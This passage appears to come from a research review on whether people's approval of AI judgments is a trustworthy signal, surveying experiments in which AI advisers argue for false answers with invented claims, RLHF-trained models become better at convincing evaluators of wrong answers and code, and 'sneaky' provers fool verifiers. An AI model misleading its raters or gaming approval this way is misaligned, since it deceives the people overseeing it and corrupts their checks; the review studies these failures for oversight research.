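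The most successful display in the fact-checking experiment would be hard to reproduce for questions of value. A quotation can help someone decide whether phosphorus feeds algae, but no document settles whether a reply to a grieving person is too blunt. An AI can show a rater both replies and perhaps describe how others reacted to similar ones. Beyond that, it can mostly offer a verdict and reasons, which misled raters in the experiment when the AI was wrong about a fact.

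Gold labels also come from people. In the fact-checking experiment, trained people could already do the task, and the researchers tested whether less skilled people could do it with help. The endorsement argument matters most where no trained group can already do the task. Jain and colleagues expect expert labels to become harder to collect as AI systems improve, and suggest that moral reasoning may already lack a good source of them. A researcher could use a panel's considered verdict as the gold label, but *t* and *f* would then measure only agreement with that panel.

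## Experiments: explanations that win approval for wrong judgments

A developer who relies on endorsements needs people to change their minds mostly when the AI is right. In the fact-checking experiment by Jain and colleagues, raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdict also accepted wrong verdicts that they would have rejected on their own. Experiments on other tasks help show how common this is and how much of it the explanation causes.

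### Wrong labels without an explanation

People approve some wrong AI judgments even when nobody argues for them. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 US crowdworkers to mark ten labels on tables of companies' greenhouse gas emissions as correct or incorrect. Each label gave a figure, "according to the AI", for one year and one category of emissions. The researchers had written the labels themselves, so they knew which were wrong, and they based the errors on mistakes that language models had made in earlier work.

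Crowdworkers approved about 18% of the labels with a mistyped number and 23% of those with a figure from the wrong year or category. But they approved 69% of the labels with a figure that broke one of the task's definitions, even though the rules were at the bottom of every screen. A developer who seeds mostly typing errors would therefore get a much lower false endorsement rate than one who seeds conceptual errors.

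About 1,230 of the crowdworkers had answered a survey about AI a week earlier. Those with a more favourable view of AI left more wrong labels uncorrected and were less accurate overall. Sceptics caught more errors but also rejected more correct labels. Four of the seven labels that counted towards the scores were wrong, a mix that favours suspicious people. If only one label in twenty were wrong, the sceptics' false alarms might outweigh the errors they caught.

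Crowdworkers under 35 also missed more errors than older ones. More than half of the crowdworkers had not taken the survey, and this group performed much like the people who favoured AI. Beck and colleagues regard the group as typical of the US annotators a project would normally get, so a developer who hires in the usual way may get fairly trusting raters.

Half of the crowdworkers had to type in the correct figure whenever they rejected a label. They rejected fewer labels than the other half did, both wrong and right. If approving a label takes one click and rejecting it takes extra work, people are likely to endorse more wrong labels and more right ones. Offering a bonus to the most accurate tenth of crowdworkers made no clear difference.

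### Adding an explanation

In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) asked 320 people to predict either whether a student would pass a course or whether someone's income was above a certain level. Everyone saw a table of facts about the person and a prediction from GPT-4o, which was right about 70% of the time. One group saw nothing else, while the other three also saw an explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. Each participant made 20 predictions and learned after each one whether it was correct.

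The explanations did not significantly change accuracy. They did make people follow the AI more often, but only the neutral explanations produced a clearly significant increase. The increase for persuasive explanations fell just short of significance, and reliance seemed to taper off with the extremely persuasive ones, perhaps because their exaggerated language put people off.

Marusich and colleagues found that much of the increase in reliance came from people following wrong predictions more often. People who saw only the prediction followed it more often when it was right than when it was wrong, and this gap narrowed when they also saw an explanation. The researchers had not planned to compare right and wrong predictions, so this result is weaker evidence than the overall rise in reliance.

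The lack of change in accuracy is not strong evidence by itself either. If an AI is right 70% of the time and people follow it five percentage points more often, whether it is right or wrong, their accuracy rises by only two points, which an experiment of this size could easily miss.

These explanations may not help people tell right predictions from wrong ones because GPT-4o had only the facts that participants could already see. It could point out that a student had never failed a class, but participants could see that in the table. In the experiment by Jain and colleagues, the most useful display gave raters quotations they had not seen. An explanation that only interprets information the rater already has can still make a prediction seem better supported.

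### Changing labels on news articles

Wang, Khatiwada and colleagues (2026), in *The Explanation Makes Sense*, studied a more subjective task. They asked 124 crowdworkers to label short news extracts as left, centre or right and to rate their confidence. The crowdworkers then saw a GPT-4o label with an explanation and could change their answer. Half of them saw a one-sentence explanation, and the other half saw three bullet points.

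The researchers compared the labels with the political leaning that AllSides, a media-rating organisation, assigns to each publisher. This standard is questionable, because a conservative paper can publish a neutral paragraph. Still, two trained researchers who labelled the same extracts matched it 90% and 82% of the time, while GPT-4o matched it only 49% of the time.

| | AI label matched the reference | AI label differed from it |
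|---|---|---|
| People who agreed with the AI before seeing its label | 68% | 55% |
| People who agreed with it afterwards | 76% | 68% |
| People who first disagreed, then adopted its label | 27% | 31% |
| Rise in confidence on a seven-point scale | 0.46 | 0.45 |

The third row follows from the counts that Wang and colleagues report. People who disagreed with the AI were about as likely to adopt its label when it differed from the reference label as when it matched. Across the whole experiment, people changed 51 of 372 labels. They moved to the reference label 19 times, away from it 19 times, and from one non-matching label to another 13 times, so their match with the reference stayed at 47%.

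Among people who first disagreed with the AI, 42% adopted its label after reading a three-bullet explanation, compared with 15% after reading a one-sentence explanation. The counts imply that the longer explanations persuaded these people about as often when the AI matched the reference (43%) as when it did not (42%). These percentages come from small numbers, and the comparison between lengths is imperfect because the AI gave a different label with the longer explanation for 8 of the 60 articles.

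No group saw the AI's label without an explanation, and none reread the articles without AI help. Some of the added confidence may therefore have come from reading the extract twice, and some of the changed labels from seeing the AI's label. Even so, people became more confident, although their labels got no closer to the reference.

They also agreed with one another more, with agreement rising from 0.18 to 0.28 on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect agreement. This happened because they had read the same AI output, but developers often treat agreement between raters as a sign of quality. Beck and colleagues warn that studies of AI-suggested labels may overestimate quality for this reason.

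### Arguing for true and false answers

In both experiments the AI explained its own labels, so researchers could not choose when it would be wrong. Other researchers have asked AI systems to defend wrong answers. Marusich and colleagues cite a 2025 paper in which Danry and colleagues found that deceptive explanations changed people's beliefs about misinformation more often than honest ones did.

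*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments that compare arguments for true and false answers. Participants answered 30 two-option questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic, such as whether the Earth, shrunk to the size of a billiard ball, would be smoother than the ball. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, for up to five minutes each, and answered again. The adviser was usually an AI system that the researchers had told to defend a particular answer as persuasively as possible, using false statements if necessary.

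In the first experiment, the last conversation was about a question the participant had felt unsure about. The adviser always defended the opposite answer, which was right about half the time. It persuaded 76% of participants when it was right and 82% when it was wrong, a difference that was not significant. Participants' average confidence rose from 21% to 76%, while their accuracy went from 51% to 47%.

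People were less likely to switch to a wrong answer when they had been confident in the right one. Jones and colleagues pooled the conversations in which the adviser's earlier record could not distort the comparison, and estimated how often people would switch at different levels of confidence. The first two rows below give those estimates, and the last two give results from the fourth experiment, where participants' confidence averaged about 90% and the adviser was either OpenAI's GPT-5 or another participant.

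| | Switched to a right answer | Switched to a wrong answer | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI adviser, person 50% confident | 83% | 82% | 1.0 |
| AI adviser, person 90% confident | 77% | 60% | 1.3 |
| AI adviser, fourth experiment | 78% | 63% | 1.2 |
| Human adviser, fourth experiment | 65% | 33% | 2.0 |

These rates cover only cases where the adviser disagreed with the person, and so where an endorsement could correct the person's judgment. The ratio works like *t/f*. At 50% confidence it is about 1, so a change of mind carries almost no information.

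This is a serious problem for the endorsement argument because AI feedback is most valuable when people could not have reached the judgment themselves, and they will often be unsure in those cases. Choosing only confident raters is not a safe solution, because 45% of the answers that people gave with at least 90% confidence in these experiments were wrong. The researchers had picked questions that people often get wrong, so the figure would probably be lower on ordinary questions.

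### Human and AI advisers

In the fourth experiment, human advisers were 32 percentage points more persuasive when they argued for the truth than when they argued for a falsehood. For GPT-5, the gap was 15 points, which fell just short of statistical significance. The difference between the two gaps was not significant either, so the experiment does not establish that AI weakens the advantage of truth. The evidence is clearer that GPT-5 was more persuasive overall. Across all rounds, people ended up agreeing with it 83% of the time and with human advisers 65% of the time.

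Human advisers had particular trouble defending answers they believed were false. When they had to argue for an answer they had rejected earlier, they persuaded 74% of people if it was true and 26% if it was false. When they argued for their original answer, the rates were 56% and 43%, a difference that was not significant. So sincere human mistakes may be harder to detect than attempts to defend something the speaker doesn't believe.

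AI advisers also sometimes abandoned a false answer they had been assigned to defend, especially when the participant disagreed. They did this in 8% of conversations about a false answer, but in only one of 1,467 about a true answer. When the researchers removed these cases, the advantage of true answers in the pooled data shrank slightly and fell just short of statistical significance. GPT-5 never gave up its assigned answer in 702 conversations, whereas the older GPT-4.5, which the researchers used in the first three experiments, sometimes did. If newer models are better at sticking to an assigned position, people may lose one of the clues that an answer is false.

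### When a conversation helps

The third experiment gives some evidence in favor of explanations. Some participants talked with the AI, while others saw only its recommended answer. In the first four rounds, participants who disagreed with the AI and never learned the correct answers responded as follows.

| | AI's answer was right | AI's answer was wrong | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saw only the answer | 25% switched | 32% switched | 0.8 |
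| Talked with the AI | 81% switched | 48% switched | 1.7 |

Conversation made people much more willing to accept right answers and only somewhat more willing to accept wrong ones. Discussion may have exposed weaknesses in the false arguments that people could not see from a recommendation alone. However, Jones and colleagues had not planned this comparison, and in the first round alone, the acceptance rates after a conversation were 65% for right answers and 59% for wrong ones, too close to establish a difference.

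In the fifth round, the AI argued against the correct answer that each participant had been surest of. Among those who had received no feedback, 44% abandoned that answer after a conversation, compared with fewer than 20% of those who saw only the AI's answer. An explanation can therefore help people tell right answers from wrong ones and still lead them to approve many more wrong answers.

Feedback also changed how much people trusted the adviser. Some participants learned the correct answer after each conversation. In the fifth round, they followed the AI 67% of the time if it had been right in all four earlier rounds, and 21% of the time if it had been wrong in all four. Without feedback, the rates were 38% and 48%, which did not differ significantly.

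Developers could give raters similar feedback by telling them when they approve a seeded error. But this might make raters warier of the AI without making them better at judging its arguments. Participants in the first experiment also got feedback after every conversation, yet on the last question they were no more likely to accept a true answer than a false one. When they were unsure, 61% still followed an AI that had just been wrong four times in a row.

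Asking raters how reliable the AI seems would not solve this. In the second experiment, which had no feedback, participants followed an AI that had made four mistakes (89% of the time) about as often as one that had been right (90%). Yet in a survey afterwards, they said the first AI had been wrong more often.

### Political persuasion and explaining labels

Jones and colleagues cite two 2026 papers with Hackenburg as first author, in which AI systems influenced political opinions as effectively as expert political consultants and expert debaters. These results make it harder to assume that raters will see through a bad argument just because a machine wrote it.

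Success in political persuasion can't be used to estimate how often people will approve a wrong AI label, because persuading voters and explaining a label are different tasks. A campaigner tries to change an opinion and can choose whichever arguments work best, while the people judging the campaign may have no agreed answer to score it against. Someone who reviews an AI label has a particular answer in front of them and can often compare it with the explanation. If the AI says a summary omits a date, the rater can look for the date.

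Some features of labelling may make people easier to persuade. Few people are as attached to an answer about billiard balls as voters often are to their political views. Jones and colleagues report that similar persuasion experiments usually shift agreement by about 5 to 15 percentage points, while the average shift in some of their own conditions was as high as 48 points. They suggest that participants may have deferred to the AI because the questions were factual, they had little emotional stake in the answers, and the instructions called it an "advisor". The AI also always opposed the participant in the last round, which left more room for opinions to move. Paid raters reviewing hundreds of labels are in a similar position, except that the AI will often agree with them.

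### Labels that mention human involvement

Telling readers that people approved a developer's AI feedback could affect how critically those readers judge the AI's reasoning. In *Label Over Logic?*, Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026) tested a related effect with 505 people, who rated the logic of 32 short comments on news articles. Half of the comments contained a fallacy, such as arguing that a practice is right because it is traditional.

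People had written all the comments with AI assistance, but the researchers gave participants different information about them. One group saw no source, and each of the others saw one of four labels. The average ratings of the fallacious comments, on a scale from 1 to 5, were:

| Source shown to participants | Logic rating for fallacious comments |
|---|---|
| None | 2.40 |
| AI | 2.53 |
| AI with human assistance | 2.59 |
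| Human with AI assistance | 3.37 |
| Human | 3.35 |

Sound comments received similar ratings under every label, about 3.8 on average, so crediting a human as the main author reduced the gap between sound and fallacious comments from about 1.4 points to 0.5. Participants who saw these two labels also finished about three minutes sooner on average, but were just as confident as those who saw the other labels. Nahar and colleagues think the faster participants relied on the label instead of examining the argument closely.

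"AI with human assistance" is probably the closest description of AI feedback that people have reviewed, and that label made flawed reasoning little or no more credible. Participants took it to mean that people had refined an AI's ideas, whereas they took "human with AI assistance" to mean that AI had polished a person's ideas. A developer who describes the human role accurately may therefore avoid most of this effect, while one who makes AI judgments sound human could make mistakes in those judgments easier to accept. The experiment did not test labels such as "approved by human reviewers", which readers could interpret either way.

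The unlabelled comments also provide some evidence in favour of human checking. Participants separated sound comments from fallacious ones by about 1.4 points. Among the three AI systems in the main comparison, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash had the largest average gap, about 1.2 points. This does not prove that people were better judges, because they may use rating scales differently from AI systems. But it suggests that people can recognise bad reasoning when an argument is short, the evidence they need is on the page, and they have had a brief introduction to the kinds of mistake to look for.

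### How far the findings apply

The conversations with advisers are limited evidence about AI judges, because the advisers defended assigned answers and often made false claims, while developers could reasonably say that their judges are not trying to deceive anyone. But the explanations of predictions and news labels were not deliberate attempts to defend wrong answers, and they still did not clearly improve accuracy. The evidence that honest explanations increase approval of wrong judgments more than right ones is weaker, because it comes from an unplanned comparison in one experiment and relies on disputed gold labels in the other.

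The AI systems were also often wrong. The news labels matched the reference about half the time, and in the last round of the first experiment with advisers, the AI was right about half the time by design. If the AI were more accurate, people's changes of mind would more often be improvements, but this would not help them identify its remaining mistakes.

Most of the experiments measured the effect of a single explanation or a short exchange. In the first experiment with advisers, conversations averaged 1.2 minutes. Raters who can ask for more evidence might do better, but an AI might persuade them more often if it keeps offering new explanations or has learned from training which ones people approve.

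The ban on outside sources is a more important limitation. The AI made at least one false statement in 94% of the conversations where it defended a false answer, compared with 7% of those where it defended a true one. Participants with a textbook might have caught many of these statements. Access to sources does not fully protect people, though, because the raters who over-relied on the AI in the fact-checking experiment could search the web.

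Specialists might also resist bad explanations better than students and crowdworkers do. Jones and colleagues found that participants who rated their own expertise higher were no harder to persuade, but only 3% of the ratings were "advanced", so this is weak evidence about real experts. Participants who enjoy effortful thinking were somewhat harder to persuade, which suggests that developers should choose raters for their willingness to examine an argument as well as for their knowledge.

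Experts would probably catch more of the conceptual errors in the emissions tables, because they know the definitions. They would have less advantage over lay people on questions that are new or disputed in their own field. If experts are as unsure about such questions as the students were about physics, their approval may be just as weak a guide to whether the AI is right.

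## Training experiments: models rewarded for approval

In the experiments on explanations, people's reactions had no effect on the AI system. Training on approval feeds people's reactions back into the model, so its later explanations come to resemble the ones people approved of.

Training can raise the approval rate by making more outputs correct or by making outputs more convincing, and the reward is the same either way. A model that can't work out the right answers can still learn to be more convincing.

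Suppose raters accept more of an AI judge's challenges when it cites the town council's records. Training on their approval will lead the judge to cite records more often, including genuine but misleading entries like the one for the Tarn Street bridge, so a false endorsement rate measured before training may not apply afterwards.

### Answers and programs trained for approval

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether RLHF makes wrong outputs more convincing to people. They distinguish three rewards: true correctness, which the developer wants; the human rating, which a person decides in limited time; and the training reward, an automatic substitute for the human rating. Only the training reward shapes the model, so the model will mislead people only if whatever raises that reward also persuades them.

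For a reading task, the researchers used QuALITY, a set of questions about passages averaging about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words). Each question had two answers, the correct one and the most tempting wrong one, and the model had to pick one and argue for it. For a programming task, they used APPS, a set of algorithmic problems. The model wrote a Python program for each problem, and the program counted as correct if it passed every test. Each problem had 34 tests on average.

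The researchers trained two versions of the reading model. One used a task-specific reward model, trained on people's judgments of similar answers and arguments in the debate experiments by Khan and colleagues. The other used a general reward model, trained on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two chatbots. There were too few human ratings of programs to train a reward model, so the researchers rewarded the programming model for passing the two easiest tests for each problem. This imitated the people in a pilot study, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. This reward's correlation with human ratings was 0.59, close to the 0.63 between human raters.

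The researchers recruited 35 people through the freelancing site Upwork, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, to judge the answers. They had three minutes for each answer and could see the passage. Ten students with Python experience judged the programs. They had ten minutes for each one and could write and run their own tests. Evaluators in both groups earned more for correct judgments and did not know whether an output came from before or after RLHF. They rated their confidence that each output was correct, and a rating above 50% counted as approval.

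| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Evaluators' error rate | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs that people approved | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three settings. The last row, the false endorsement rate *f*, covers only questions the model got wrong both before and after training, so a different mix of questions doesn't explain the result.

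The table also gives a rough estimate of how many extra approvals went to wrong outputs. Every approval raises the approval rate, but approving a wrong output raises the error rate and approving a right one lowers it. For programs, both rates rose by about 14 points, so if correctness stayed the same, virtually all the extra approvals went to wrong programs. By the same calculation, wrong answers account for about 8.4 of the 9.4 extra points of approval under the general reward. Under the task-specific reward, approved wrong answers rose by about 11 points as a share of all answers, and approved right answers fell by about 5.

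Evaluators don't seem to have become less careful. They used the full three minutes on the reading task both before and after the model was trained, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds, compared with 540). In every setting, at least 71% of evaluators made more errors when judging the trained model's output.

Wen and colleagues also found that the reading model invented evidence both before and after training, but its later inventions were more relevant. It supported one wrong answer about open-access publishing with made-up economic statistics, and the evaluator cited them as a reason to agree. It also became better at sticking to one answer. Before training, it sometimes argued for one answer and ended up supporting the other.

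The trained model's wrong programs could pass all of the three to five tests an evaluator wrote, while the earlier model's usually failed the first. In one example, the trained model's program passed only 26.8% of the full test set, compared with 58.3% for the earlier model's. But the earlier model's program was clearly organised, so its error was easy to find. The trained model's program had tangled loops, and it passed all the tests the evaluator relied on.

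In an appendix, the researchers rewarded models for true correctness instead, and had people evaluate answers to a random 160 of the original 250 questions. Correctness rose, but approval rose only slightly or fell. False approval increased much less than it had under the original rewards. On the reading task, the models' arguments were generally unconvincing because the reward did nothing to improve them, and evaluators often chose "not sure". On the programming task, evaluators became more confident and better calibrated. Approval rates therefore overstated the progress of models trained for approval and missed much of the progress of those trained for correctness.

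### The missing stories

*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026) challenges these findings. The researchers had planned to extend the experiment to AI feedback. When they ran the released code for the reading task with the general reward model, the reward rose and accuracy fell slightly, as in the original. But their trained models gave the same letter about 98% of the time, and the released starting model already answered "B" to 88.5% of questions.

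They found that the code cut each story to a few hundred tokens before giving it to the language model. GPT-4o compared the full and shortened versions and judged that about 86–88% of the shortened stories lacked the information needed to answer the question. The reward model saw only the question, the two answers and the argument, so it could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it against the story.

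In this setup, the language model could rarely learn to answer correctly, and the reward model could rarely recognize a correct answer. Chandna and colleagues gave both models the full story, switched from Llama 2 to the newer Llama 3.1, and had the language model write its argument before choosing an answer. Accuracy then rose from 49% to 72% during training, along with the reward. In the original experiment, accuracy had gone from about 52% to about 50%.

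They also made the stories incomplete again while keeping the other changes. Accuracy stayed near chance, so access to the story mattered for learning. But accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose. This conflicts with their statement that the missing information was entirely responsible for the reward hacking, in which a model gains reward without doing what the developers wanted. They also count a result as reward hacking only if accuracy falls. That excludes cases where approval rises and accuracy stays flat, which is close to what Wen and colleagues found with human evaluators.

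The re-examination has other important limits. It repaired only one of the three settings and had no human evaluators. The repaired model still got 28% of its answers wrong, and nobody measured how convincing its arguments for those answers were. The researchers were short of computing power, since each run took eight specialised processors about three days. They did not test the new model and the argument-first format separately.

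They examined the programming task but did not rerun its training. The task's code cut short roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, hard-to-read code. These limits may explain part of the rise in false approval. But if the appendix experiment used the same limits, they can't explain why false approval rose much less when models were rewarded for true correctness.

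The original researchers defended the missing story as realistic, arguing that people with limited time can't check a long article for every answer. They also said that the judges in earlier debate experiments had not read the whole story either, that training software commonly shortens texts, and that many companies lack the computing power to avoid this. Chandna and colleagues replied that the earlier judges had other information that helped them assess the arguments.

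They also objected that the original paper never mentioned these features. This is slightly unfair, because an appendix table lists the reward models' inputs without the story. But the table also leaves the story out of the language model's inputs, so a reader could easily assume it was left out for brevity.

The human results still show that people approved more wrong outputs from these particular models after training, but they are much weaker evidence that a well-built RLHF system would have the same effect. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and say this has happened in products trained on user feedback, which include OpenAI's 2025 update to GPT-4o.

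The experiment's faults make it relevant to the endorsement argument in a different way, because approval rose even though the reading model usually lacked the information to answer. A developer who tracked only approval would have thought the system was improving, but counting how often the model answered "B" would have revealed a problem. Raters who review judgments beyond their own knowledge may be in a similar position to the reward model, since they can read an argument but lack the evidence to test it.

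### Rewarding solutions that a weaker model can check

Rewarding a model only for correct answers can also make its work harder for people to check. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI tested whether training could make correct solutions to grade-school maths problems easier to verify. They first trained a model only to get the right answer. It became accurate, but its solutions grew longer and eventually became largely unintelligible. OpenAI's summary of the work, *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), reports that people with limited time made nearly twice as many errors on these solutions as on less optimised ones.

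The alternative method adds a verifier, a much smaller model that scores how likely a solution is to be correct. The model that writes the solutions is the prover. In the ideal version, the verifier's score *v(x, z)* for a solution *z* to problem *x* lies between 0 and 1, and two conditions hold:

- Completeness: the prover's solutions are always correct, and *v(x, z)* = 1 for each of them.
- Soundness: if any prover of the same kind writes an incorrect solution, *v(x, z)* = 0.

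For a human rater, this would mean endorsing every correct solution and no incorrect ones, even when the model was trained to fool the rater. Real systems can only approximate this.

In each round, the researchers first train the verifier on a mix of correct and incorrect solutions. Then they train the prover in two roles, rewarding it for convincing the verifier with correct solutions in the helpful role and with incorrect solutions in the sneaky role. The verifier trains on these new solutions in the next round, so an old trick is less likely to work again.

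In one problem, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, so the father is 45. A sneaky solution from the third round restates the problem correctly but then multiplies 3 by 5 to get Shawna's age. Every later step follows from that mistake, and the solution gives the father's age as 75.

To test whether this training also helped people, Kirchner and colleagues collected 15,983 judgments from 75 people, who had up to 45 seconds to judge each solution. People judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately and more quickly as the rounds went on. Each person saw a balance of correct and incorrect solutions, so approving more of them would not have improved accuracy. By the end, the prover solved substantially more problems than the starting model, and people could check its solutions equally well. But it improved only about half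 as much as it did when trained on correctness alone, according to OpenAI. The researchers call this loss a legibility tax.

The evidence about sneaky solutions is weaker. People became worse at judging them in later rounds, but this finding comes from a pilot with ten people. They saw the rounds in order over a month, so learning or fatigue could have affected the results.

In the version of the experiment closest to training on approval, Kirchner and colleagues rewarded the prover only for convincing the verifier. The prover learned to get high scores for wrong solutions, and the researchers stopped each round once fewer than 20% of its solutions were correct. The verifier had the whole problem, so missing information doesn't explain this failure. However, the prover was fooling a small model, not a person. Retraining the verifier on the wrong solutions usually made it harder to fool, and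 some verifiers resisted being fooled through 8,000 steps of further training. The same flawed pilot found no significant change in how well people judged these solutions.

The successful method depends on known answers. People tested the solutions, but the prover was not trained on their approval. A developer could use a similar method to train AI judges on deliberately planted errors, where the right verdict is known, but it would be much harder to use for judging which of two answers is more considerate. Kirchner and colleagues hope that training on a range of subjects with known answers would carry over to other subjects, but they tested only one set of fairly easy maths problems.

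The difference in ability between prover and verifier also matters. The method worked when the verifier's initial training used roughly a thousandth to a sixtieth of the computing power used for the prover's. With a ten-thousandth, training became unstable and the solutions degenerated into repetitive nonsense. The researchers thought their settings might be partly to blame, but also suspected that a verifier can be too weak to check the work. If so, making AI feedback easier to check may help only while people are not too far behind the AI. *Neural Interactive Proofs* adds that this form of the game has "important theoretical limitations".

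### Separating the answer from the explanation

The legibility tax might be avoidable if one model finds the answer and another explains it. In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) trained a solver for correctness, then trained a translator to rewrite the solver's solutions so that a weaker verifier could check them, while keeping the same answers. On 1,024 maths problems, the translator's solutions were right 56.9% of the time, compared with 57.0% for the solver and 22.3% for a model trained with a method similar to the original prover-verifier game.

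Kim and Lee did not test whether people could check the translations. They note that the model in the ordinary game could not reason before writing its proof, which may explain part of its poor result. Because the translator keeps the solver's answer, it has to write up wrong answers too, which are 43% of the total. The training reward discourages it from making these especially convincing, but anyone building an AI judge this way would still need to test how often people accept its wrong verdicts.

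In *Tandem Training for Language Models* (2025), a weaker model takes over from a stronger one at random points during training. The stronger model earns reward only if the weaker one can continue its reasoning successfully. This should discourage reasoning that only the stronger model can follow.

### Training and replacing the judge

Researchers also train AI judges directly. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) describes several approaches, including training on judgments from people or stronger models and having the judge reason before scoring.

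*Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) uses expert writing in place of approval. It trains a writing model alongside a judge that produces rubrics and learns to score texts such as published papers and prize-winning fiction above the model's writing. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, combine a correctness reward with a judge that learns to tell human writing from AI writing. They report that outputs became more human-like without losing the accuracy gains.

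Expert texts give the judge a standard that the model can't change through persuasion. But a judge that learns to rank expert writing above AI writing may also mark down AI writing that is better than the experts', and the endorsement argument is meant to cover those improvements.

Developers can't solve the problem just by replacing human approvers with AI judges, because plausible explanations mislead AI judges too. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 AI judges on answers to questions about images. On average, the judges rejected 42.4% of wrong answers that came without an explanation, but only 29.7% of the same answers with a plain explanation. Two of the 14 rejected more wrong answers when they saw explanations. On average, the judges also accepted more correct answers with explanations, and their ability to tell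 right from wrong did not clearly change.

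## Records from evaluation pipelines and products

Developers also have records of people accepting or rejecting AI judgments in ordinary work, where nobody has told the AI to defend a wrong answer. They usually collect these records for other purposes, and most lack information needed to estimate the true and false endorsement rates, *t* and *f*.

### Raters who saw GPT-4's objection

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) tested whether AI judges could stand in for human ones. Six chatbots answered 80 two-part questions on subjects such as writing, maths and the humanities. Fifty-eight people, mostly graduate students, compared pairs of answers without knowing which chatbots had written them, and GPT-4 judged the same pairs.

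When a rater's choice differed from GPT-4's, the screen showed GPT-4's explanation with the words "Here is a judgment that disagrees with your choice. Is it reasonable?" The notice did not say that an AI had written the judgment. Raters could call the judgment wrong, call it reasonable but keep their choice, or call it reasonable and change their choice.

They called GPT-4's judgment reasonable in 75% of cases and changed their choice in 34%. This implies that in about 41% of cases they found the judgment reasonable but kept their choice. Zheng and colleagues took the result as a sign that GPT-4 may help people judge better.

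The situation is close to the one in the endorsement argument. The AI gave its ordinary explanations, and the raters, who had already formed a view, were free to keep it and often did. They also had no reason to defer to the notice just because an AI wrote it. But they probably worked quickly, since $20 for 20 two-part questions, at about $35 an hour, implies less than two minutes per question.

An example in the paper shows how such a notice could help. A user asks for four headlines about a discovery in bio-energy that handle its ethical dilemmas carefully. GPT-4 picks one set because the other ignores the ethics. A rater who had missed the omission could confirm it in seconds by rereading the two lists.

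Other examples in the paper show GPT-4 explaining wrong verdicts. In one, the correct total for five books at $20, three at $30 and two at $45 is $280, but GPT-4 favoured a chatbot's answer of $295 and wrote out a calculation in which 100, 90 and 90 add up to 295. When the researchers asked it the question separately, it answered $280. In a test with ten maths questions, each judged twice with the order of the answers swapped, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer 14 times out of 20. Raters could catch mistakes like these by doing the addition, and for some maths questions they could also see a reference solution, but they had no such check for a travel blog post.

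The 34% figure is therefore compatible with very different outcomes. In an invented example with 100 disputes, GPT-4 is right in half.

| | Mostly improvement | Persuasion alone |
|---|---|---|
| Raters who switch when GPT-4 is right | 29 of 50 | 17 of 50 |
| Raters who switch when GPT-4 is wrong | 5 of 50 | 17 of 50 |
| All switches | 34 | 34 |
| Raters who are right afterwards | 74 of 100 | 50 of 100 |

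To tell these apart, the researchers would need to know whether GPT-4 was right in each dispute. They could ask other experts to judge the disputed pairs without seeing GPT-4's explanation or the first rater's vote, then compare how often raters switched when GPT-4 was right and when it was wrong.

The experts might not agree on a right answer to questions of taste. In those cases, the researchers could test whether raters follow whichever side the AI takes by showing raters who had agreed with GPT-4 a notice defending the other answer. Some raters may have changed their minds just from taking a second look, so another group could see a notice with no explanation.

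The follow-up also showed raters a notice only if they disagreed with GPT-4, so it could only move them towards GPT-4's choice. If a rater and GPT-4 made the same mistake, nothing prompted the rater to reconsider. Counting the changed votes would also make the judge look better even though its verdicts were the same. For example, if raters first agreed with the judge 66% of the time and switched in 34% of the remaining cases, agreement would rise to about 78%.

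### Experts who judged disputed labels blind

Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, asked who was right when AI systems disagreed with existing human labels. They took 160 examples from each of four datasets that label whether a text is consistent with a source. Four language models, including GPT-4, labelled the examples, and the researchers averaged the models' probabilities to get a single AI label and a confidence score for each example.

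Two experts then judged the disputed examples without seeing the original labels, the AI's labels or any AI explanation. They worked separately at first, then discussed the examples they disagreed on. Their agreement rose from 75.7% before the discussion to 93.2% afterwards.

In one example, the source describes Hillary Clinton as the Democratic nominee for president in 2016, and the text reads "She is the nominee in 2016." The original label was "inconsistent", but the AI labeled the text "consistent" with 98% confidence, and the experts agreed with the AI.

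The experts found errors in 6% to 21% of the original labels, depending on the dataset. The published rates imply that they sided with the AI in about 46% of disputes overall, from 28% for paraphrases to 62% for dialogue. When the AI's confidence was above 95%, they sided with it more than two-thirds of the time.

The AI found many real errors in the human labels, but it was wrong in more than half of the disputes. If reviewers had read its explanations and approved 75% of its verdicts in these disputes, they would have approved a wrong verdict in at least 29 of every 100. The 75% in Zheng and colleagues' follow-up is therefore hard to interpret without an independent verdict on each case.

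Both experts in the blind review had co-written the paper, so they had an interest in the result and knew that the examples were disputed. But hiding the labels made it much harder for them to favour the AI. The researchers found a similar pattern in SummEval, a set of 1,600 summaries that other experts had already rated. The more confident the AI was when it strongly disagreed with crowdworkers, the more likely its rating was to be closer to the experts' than the crowdworkers' was.

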